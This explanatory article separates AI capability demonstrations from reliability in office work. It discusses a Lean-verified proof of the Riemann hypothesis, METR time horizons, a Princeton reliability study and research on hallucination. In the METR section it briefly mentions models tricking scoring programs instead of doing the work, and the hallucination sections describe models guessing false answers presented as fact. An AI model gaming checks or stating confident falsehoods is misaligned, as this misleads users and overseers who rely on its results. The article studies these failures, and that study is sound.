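# AI capability demonstrations, reliability in office work, and the assessment of AI risk

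## Whether a system can do a task and whether it can be relied on to do it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is capable of a task if it can do it at all, and reliable if it does it correctly every time, in good or poor conditions and however the user words the request. People who forecast the dangers of AI tend to work from evidence of capability, while people who use AI in office work mostly experience its reliability, so the two groups can form very different views of the same product. Two results from November 2026 show how different those views can be.

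On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from a well-understood set called the trivial zeros. If they do, the count of primes up to any given size stays as close to its expected value as possible. Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note, where he wrote that he had found it working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He published no paper. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument.

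People can accept the result without trusting Claude or Alpöge. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main library of mathematics certified it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) gives four grounds for the certification. Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem was exactly the library's statement rather than a weaker one. Several proof checkers, written independently in different programming languages, accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports that he ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. Few people had expected the result. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just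 solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050.

Three days before Alpöge's announcement, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that none of the six leading models it had tested on tasks from its own staff's work met the standard it expects of an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, adds that the six included the two models at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

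### What exactly gets tested

An AI model is a program that produces text, code or images in response to an input, and its behaviour comes more from training on a very large body of data than from rules a programmer wrote. Claude and OpenAI's GPT are both families of models. A headline result may come from a version that nobody outside the company can use. Claude's earlier advance on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, in August 2026, came from an unreleased research version, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

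An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, told it to launch a business that would earn him $20,000 a year. Mollick (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the agent screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sales staff about upcoming public works. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments and wrote the first issues, a marketing plan and a price list.

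A model cannot do any of this alone, because it only produces output. It needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Usually, the model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a search, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the job is finished or something stops it. The choice of harness changes what a test measures. When OpenAI compared how often GPT-6 Astra and other companies' models produced unwanted outcomes, it ran them all in one generic harness to make the comparison fair, and left out protections it normally adds to its own products. That is a sensible way to compare models, but it means OpenAI tested a slightly different system from the one its customers use.

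Most published comparisons come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred simulated customer-service conversations scored on whether the agent issues the correct refund. The score depends on the model, the harness, and elicitation, which is the effort someone puts into getting the model to perform as well as it can. In Mollick's account, elicitation mattered a lot when he asked Fable 5.2 to rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but, in Mollick's word, joyless. The second was a children's game. After more feedback, he had a site that he thought would have taken people months to put together. Each repair took minutes, but Mollick had to point out every problem. The finished site is therefore good evidence of what Fable 5.2 can do when a demanding professor guides it,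 and weaker evidence of what a busy person would get from one request.

### Demonstrations, best cases and reliability

A capability demonstration shows that a system can do something at least once, under conditions chosen by whoever runs the test. Best-case performance is the system's best result from many attempts with the best tools. Reliability covers both how consistently the system does a task correctly across repeated runs, changed wording and changed conditions, and how bad its failures are.

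An old car with an unreliable engine can start but can't be relied on to start. A film of it starting proves that it can, and that anyone who calls it scrap is wrong. If the owner moves it to a heated garage, borrows a fresh battery, turns the key twenty times and keeps the best film, the film is still genuine, but it makes the car look better than it is. Before taking a job across town, the owner needs to know how many mornings in a hundred the car starts, whether frost makes a difference, and whether it is more likely to fail in the driveway or in the fast lane, and no number of good films can show this.

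Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car-making worked out long ago that they needed to measure reliability separately from average performance. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan borrow from those fields and split reliability into four parts, which they explain using the example of a dependable coworker. That coworker gets the same thing right today and tomorrow (consistency), copes when conditions are imperfect (robustness), admits to being unsure (calibration), and makes mistakes that somebody can usually fix (safety, in a narrow sense). They tested agents built on 14 models released over 18 months. They ran every task five times with the instructions reworded, broke some of the tools on purpose, and asked the agents how confident they were.

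Accuracy, the average success rate, rose substantially over the 18 months, but reliability rose only modestly. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it under identical conditions, and they handled server crashes better than paraphrased instructions. Calibration was the weakest area. On one of the two benchmarks, most models were no better than chance at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

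Rabanser and colleagues raise some of the objections to this themselves. Their choice of measures is partly subjective. If accuracy climbs high enough, the pattern of the remaining failures may also stop mattering, although they think unattended, high-stakes work would need accuracy somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that the current kind of agent is on course for it. A straight line through their data reaches perfect reliability in three years, but they distrust it because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also designed their measures so that a gain in accuracy would not automatically count as a gain in reliability. Ordinary speech and the definition given above don't separate the two so strictly, since nobody would rely on a system that fails a task the same way every time, even though it is perfectly consistent.

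All 14 models are older than the ones in the November results, so their scores are dated. Mollick thinks the kinds of weaknesses have changed too. He found few simple errors or invented facts when he used Fable 5.2. The weaknesses he did find were in taste and judgment, which are harder to describe and probably harder to count.

Given these distinctions, the two November results are compatible. The Riemann proof is about as pure a demonstration of capability as possible, because the search for it had to succeed only once. If, for illustration, the search had produced a thousand broken arguments for every sound one, it would have taken more time and computing power, but the checkers would have rejected the broken ones and the surviving proof would be just as valid. Epoch's office tests were close to the opposite extreme. In the October round, each model got about as much context as a new hire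 would, one attempt per task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Research reports have no equivalent of Lean to check them, so if the model misreads a result, the mistake stays in until a person finds it.

### The argument, and three things it might show

Some critics of AI risk forecasts draw a larger lesson from the everyday failures. Put as explicitly as possible, it goes like this:

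1. AI systems that people have put to use fail often at ordinary work.
2. Claims about what AI can do rest on demonstrations and benchmarks.
3. Forecasts of the risks from AI rest on those claims.
4. So the claims about capability and the forecasts of risk both deserve less trust.

Step 1 gets the most space because "fail often" covers many kinds of failure. The sections on repeated runs and long tasks, on false statements, and on simple tasks that defeat strong systems describe the failures themselves. The sections on office tests, on agents at work, and on adoption and productivity cover how much those failures matter in practice. The section on why demonstrations and scores differ from everyday performance covers step 2. The section on which risks need reliable AI covers step 3, and the section on risk forecasts considers steps 3 and 4 together. The conclusion also ends with step 4.

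One reaction to the Riemann proof illustrates step 3. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post written within days of the proof by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he says includes the work of improving AI. His forecast of risk is based directly on a single demonstration, so it loses support if demonstrations are poor evidence.

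But step 4 does not follow from the other three as stated. "Less trust" could refer to at least three conclusions, and people who make the argument often switch between them. They might mean that the capability claims are false, that the claims are true but so narrow that success in one setting is weak evidence of success in another, or that the claims are true and perhaps even broad but of little use in assessing harm.

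Failures at office work are weak evidence against a specific claim about what an AI system can do. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the proven lower bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic said it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a Scientific American headline corrected readers who had heard that the hypothesis had been proved. The claim that AI had proved it was false in August but true in November. In both months, people could check the claim by looking at the mathematics and at who had verified it, but not by looking at Claude's record with spreadsheets.

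Mollick defines artificial general intelligence as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. His own verdict on whether Fable 5.2 qualifies is "almost". The claim that such a system exists is a general claim about ordinary work, so a test in which six leading models all fall short of an employee's standard counts directly against it. How much the failures show therefore depends on what someone claimed, and enthusiasts do not always distinguish general claims from narrower ones.

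The charge of narrowness is more serious. Williams raises the possibility that the abilities needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis don't carry over far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so a model could settle the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. There is a hint of this even within mathematics, in the guide to the proof that Rubinstein has been writing for human readers with help from several AI models. Two days after Alpöge's release, the draft ran to 265 pages and still reduced the result to thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. The computer-checked proof was already complete, though two days is very little time and the guide may catch up. Yudkowsky would answer that "anything you can definitely test" is not narrow. The disagreement is then about how much of the work that matters, for the economy or for danger, has a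 test as decisive as a proof checker. Making a program run faster has such a test, planning a wedding does not, and much scientific research seems to fall somewhere in between.

Under the third conclusion, the capability is real and the question is what follows from it. A proof about prime numbers does no harm in itself, so linking it to a catastrophe requires a threat model, meaning a step-by-step account of how a particular harm would come about. The failures matter much more to some steps of such an account than to others. Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, well short of weapons grade; he was worried about where the same process might lead. One possible route is AI improving AI. That work might resemble the search for a proof, in that researchers can discard failed attempts and keep the one that passes the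 test, so an agent that fails nine times in ten could still succeed. An agent running a power station unattended can't discard its failures in this way. The office tests therefore offer only limited reassurance, because a model that writes a poor research report on its only attempt may still do damage in a setting where one success in many attempts is enough.

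## How success rates behave over repeated runs and long tasks

People who test AI systems use three measures of success: pass@1 is the chance that one run succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed.

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds on the next. A single run fails with probability 1 − p, so all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case there is at least one success. This gives:

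pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight runs, since all eight would fail in only one of every 100 million sets of eight. Its chance of succeeding in all eight is just 43%. An agent with only a 10% chance on each run still has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight runs, and a 99% chance in 44 runs.

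A high pass@k is only useful to someone who can tell which run succeeded. Mathematicians with a proof checker can do this, and so can some attackers (see the section on which risks need reliable AI). A manager who has eight different market reports, only one of them correct, usually can't tell which one to trust.

Pass@1 alone cannot settle how an agent will behave over many runs. Three systems with the same average accuracy can differ a great deal:

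| System | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 90% chance on every task | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |
| Always solves half the tasks, has an 80% chance on the rest | 90% | almost 100% | 58% |
| Always solves nine tasks in ten, never solves the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The last system is much easier to work with because its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those to somebody else, whereas the first system could fail on any task. But running the last system again never helps. When p varies from task to task, the formulas above, with the average accuracy put in for p, give the lowest possible pass^k and the highest possible pass@k. Real systems fall within those limits.

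Testers also have to estimate these numbers from a handful of runs. They usually calculate the fraction of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate instead gives 64%, and on average this method overestimates pass^2.

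### Errors over a long task

The same multiplication applies within a single run. If a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the result, the task succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. If the success rate per step rises to 99.9%, the task succeeds 90% of the time. A small improvement in each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in what an agent can do.

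Few real tasks divide neatly into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with time, specifically the time a skilled person would need. He assumed that the agent has the same chance of going wrong in each minute of that human time. A two-day task is then just two one-day tasks in a row. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, and the only curve that behaves this way is exponential decay, as in radioactivity:

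S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and T50 is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Solving for t gives T50 × log₂(1/p), the longest task the agent can complete with probability p. The table applies this to an agent with a half-life of 10 hours. The last column gives Ord's rough estimates of how long each level of success lags behind the 50% level, if the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every seven months.

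| Required success rate | Share of T50 | Longest task if T50 is 10 hours | Lag behind the 50% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 hours | none |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 3.2 hours | 1 year |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 1.5 hours | 2 years |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 9 minutes | 4 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 52 seconds | 6 years |

On this model, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks longer than a day's work succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of a few minutes. The lags depend on the pace of progress. If the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every four months instead of every seven, the four-year lag shrinks to about two years.

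### How METR estimates time horizons

Ord fitted his curve to data from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first pays professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. The version of the test it used until November 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each scored by a program. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, about four people typically try each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's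 estimate.

The agent then gets the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the routine: staff pick a suitable harness using a small separate set of tasks, launch six runs of every task in the main set, and look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program rather than doing the work. Finally, they fit a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

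Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and α and β are fitted separately for each model. The curve starts near 100% for short tasks and falls towards zero as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

A ten-hour horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR timed were new to each task. An employee who already knows the project would often need less time, so METR suggests comparing the agent to a new hire or a freelancer.

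The horizons have grown so fast that METR has had trouble measuring them. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures reproduced in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, though Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and advises against taking the number literally. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks and the best models could already do nearly all of them. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then scored at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR now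 warns that measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks are unreliable.

METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. By METR's usual convention, "can finish" means succeeding about half the time. The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, where the models did worse. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

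The 80% horizon of the newest models is harder to estimate. If their 50% horizon is a 40-hour week, Ord's model puts the 80% horizon at about 13 hours, while the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons puts it at about 7. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a third estimate, extrapolated from other benchmarks, of 26.7 hours for the best models as of September. He finds that this is 133 times the 80% horizon implied by OpenAI's reports on its own staff's use of AI, and 177 times the one implied by Google's, which makes those horizons about 12 minutes and 9 minutes of human work.

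Naam concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading about real work. The gap is too large to ignore, but it combines differences in the tasks, the scoring and possibly the models. He answers the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. The 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible tasks. If no one can do a quarter of the tasks in a set, no agent can reach 80% at any length. Time-horizon analysis also has problems with a set of freelance projects, which the section on office tests covers.

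### Where independence fails

These calculations assume that runs or steps are independent and that any error makes the task fail. Neither assumption is quite true, so actual success rates can be higher or lower than the calculated ones.

Failures cluster on particular tasks. In METR's example, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the model's 50% horizon. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six runs would have succeeded on fewer than 2% of the tasks. GPT-5's results were therefore far more repeatable than its 50% success rate suggests. Extra attempts also helped far less than that rate suggests, because six coin tosses would have produced at least one success on 98% of tasks, and GPT-5 can't have managed that on much more than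 two thirds.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, found the same problem when they reanalysed METR's data for 26 AI systems. They call the assumption that runs are independent "certainly wrong", and built a model in which repeated runs of one system on one task tend to succeed or fail together. Their model also lets difficulty rise unevenly with task length. They found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a system whose horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart.

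The flat stretch fits poorly with Ord's model, in which success falls steadily with every extra minute. The model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, the ratio was 0.25 (15 minutes against 59). METR's revised figures from March 2026, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites, give about 0.36. For GPT-5 the ratio was 0.18. Ord's model is passable as a rule of thumb for estimating the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon.

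Extending the estimates to 99% reliability is much less safe. For GPT-5, Ord's curve gives a 99% horizon of 2 minutes, while a curve of METR's type drawn through the same model's 50% and 80% horizons gives about half a minute. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could change the result. The 9 minutes in the table above is best taken as an illustration of how much shorter tasks must be for high reliability, and could easily be several times too high or too low.

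Agents can also repair their own errors. Kwa and colleagues list the ability to adapt to mistakes among the main reasons horizons have grown. Repairs make a large difference because they reduce the error rate at every step. If the agent with a 1% error rate per step catches and fixes nine errors in ten, its error rate falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which models asked to reconsider their answers also spoiled correct ones. If each check that fixes nine errors in ten also spoils one correct step in a hundred, the agent's chance falls to 33%, slightly below the 37% it would have without checking.

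Early errors can also make later ones more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which models that answered without first reasoning at length made more errors per step once earlier errors had built up. When Qwen3 did reason first, its accuracy was still fairly stable at the hundredth turn. An agent that writes a wrong assumption into its notes and then builds on it is less likely to succeed than the 0.99^100 calculation implies.

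People seem to cope with long tasks better than Ord's model would predict. In the METR data he used, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, their success rate would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Another possible explanation he gives is that the data combine people of different ability. The strongest people account for a larger share of the successes on longer tasks, so the overall success rate falls more slowly even without any error correction.

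### The Princeton reliability study

METR's method and Ord's model describe an agent by how often it succeeds. A group at Princeton University set out to measure the aspects of reliability that success rates leave out. The previous section introduced the group's early results on 14 models released over 18 months. A later version, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), covers 15 models released over 24 months. The oldest is GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

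The Princeton group used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant, which require browsing the web, handling files and combining several steps. In tau-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer-service representative. It talks with a simulated customer and can change bookings and issue refunds in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26.

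Besides five identical runs of each task, the tests included five rewordings written by GPT-4o, tools that failed 20% of the time, and changes to details such as date formats and field names. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, to zero wherever they could, and another AI model judged whether the agent had broken any rules. From all this the researchers calculated twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1:

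| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| | Kinds of action | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent takes each kind of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits that turn one run's sequence of actions into another's |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average variation in cost, time and so on (standard deviation divided by mean) |
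| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with changed formats and names |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
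| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for a success, 0 for a failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the violations, at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 each |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability (measured by the Brier score). Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because averaging could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and disastrously the other 1%.

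Outcome consistency is the metric closest to pass^k. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails all five. It scores 0.36 with four successes and 0.04 with three. Of the three systems with 90% accuracy above, the one that always solves the same nine tasks in ten would score 1, and the one with a 90% chance on every task would score about 0.64. Readers spotted a mistake in this calculation in the first draft, so the range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser and colleagues gave when they announced the draft may no longer hold. Five runs are also too few to rule out luck. An agent with a 50% chance on every task should score 0, but would get about 0.2 by chance.

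Reliability still lagged behind accuracy with the extra model and the correction included. Overall reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, and the gap between pass@k and pass^k remained wide. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but carried them out in a different order, and the cost of a run varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a problem and so vary more in which one they use.

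Rewording a request still caused more trouble than broken tools or changed formats. An agent might handle "cancel my subscription" but fail on "end my plan", although the latest models were generally a little better. Some of this matters less in an office, where a person can ask again. But an agent that handles thousands of customers gets thousands of phrasings, and the customers don't know which ones work.

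The clearest change since the draft is in calibration, which had improved noticeably in recent models, Claude in particular. But a well-calibrated agent may still be unable to recognise its own failures. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence scores don't show its owner which results to check. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. It generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Discrimination is the more important metric for anyone who wants to let an agent work alone and review only the doubtful cases.

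Rule-breaking became rarer, and most violations were minor. The most common were wrong charges and refunds.

The study lists several of its own limits: two benchmarks, one harness for each, and a temperature setting that may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research papers, strongly recommended accepting the draft but objected that equal weights don't suit every use, since a bank cares more about severe errors than about variable costs. The reviewer also doubted that a model's own report of its confidence is a good basis for measuring predictability, and asked whether some of the twelve metrics overlap, in which case the overall score would count the same quality twice. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) builds on the four dimensions and adds two for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory: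 whether they can recover from a failure, and whether people can keep control of them.

The overall score also depends on accuracy more than the researchers intended. An agent that claims complete certainty on every task gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so solving more tasks raises its reliability score even though it is no better at knowing when it is wrong. This flaw makes the central finding harder to dismiss, because rising accuracy should have raised the overall score, and on GAIA the score barely moved.

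Princeton's online dashboard for the study shows the same pattern over the same 24 months. All 15 models are still older than the ones in the November results.

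## Why models state falsehoods, and how often they do

Some of the newest models in the Princeton study were still poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In everyday use, this weakness shows up as hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

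*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces models' false statements to training text in which many facts appear only once, and to tests that reward a lucky guess more than "I don't know". Published in Nature, it is a revised version of an earlier paper with four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI.

### Facts with no pattern behind them

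A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. Base models rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes, because spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur constantly. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, however many it has memorised. But the text it learned to imitate usually has a date where a date belongs, so the model produces one anyway.

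Kalai and colleagues prove this by turning writing into sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random false ones, and use the model to sort them. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Then:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since everyone has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. The last term, δ, compares the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts with how often those statements really occur in the text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A model with no information about a set of birthdays sorts about half the pile wrongly, so the formula puts its error rate near 100%.

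"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many facts a model will lack. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once. The chance that the next sighting is a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how much is missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get Einstein's wrong, because so many documents repeat it.

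The proof assumes training text without errors. Real text has plenty, and models can copy them, so the true rates are probably higher.

### Tests that reward guessing

Customers seldom use a base model. Developers train it further to follow instructions and to stop making things up. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after this training partly because of how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined worked this way.

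OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone, although it gave almost three times as many false answers.

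The remedy they propose is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the examiner chooses. A model that is right with probability c can then expect this score from answering:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The result is above zero only when c is greater than t. For an answer held with 60% confidence, it works out as follows:

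| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong marking) | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2; the Nature version has 3.

For the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA's 4,326 questions on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested a simple fix in which the model answers twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary marking, the fix reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the marking scheme, the fix improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the fix, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

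The negative scores are hard to reconcile with the theory. If models guessed only because guessing raises their scores, telling them the penalty for wrong answers should have reduced guessing more. They did abstain more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough, which suggests that they also misjudge what they know. Kalai and colleagues could reply that one line in a question can't undo years of development under the old marking. The experiment doesn't settle this, because it compares ways of marking existing models, not models trained under different marking.

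### Measured rates in late 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that does charge for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An AI agent wrote them from authoritative sources, and they are hard. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The models have no search engine or other tools, and their instructions are to answer only if confident. Another model marks the answers. Artificial Analysis reports three figures:

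accuracy = right / all questions

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − right)

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 50%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions.

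As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score (67) and the highest accuracy (79%) on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The net score is accuracy minus the share of questions the model got wrong, which was 12%. The table compares these results with those of earlier leaders. Missing figures were calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Figures from | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
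|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 5 | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | −10 | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | before October 2026 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

GPT-5.5 answered many more questions correctly than GPT-5, but it gave wrong answers to a slightly larger share of the rest instead of declining them. Its hallucination rate, which measures that share, was therefore higher even though it gave fewer wrong answers overall. The remaining questions may also be harder to decline. OpenAI points out that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge has to assess whether it can answer correctly. Artificial Analysis once listed a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest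 hallucination rate, 1%. A model that never answers would have a rate of zero, and its net score of zero would have placed it fourth out of 36 at the benchmark's launch.

Large models can now have low rates too. Two of Google's, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, are at 4%. Neither is in the top three on net score, so their accuracy in those runs can't be much above 65%. They leave more questions unanswered than Fable 5.2 does but give at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against its 12. Which is better depends on what a mistake costs. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5.2's score would drop to 43, and a model with Gemini's hallucination rate could beat it by knowing only half the answers. (Fable might abstain more often if it knew the penalty.)

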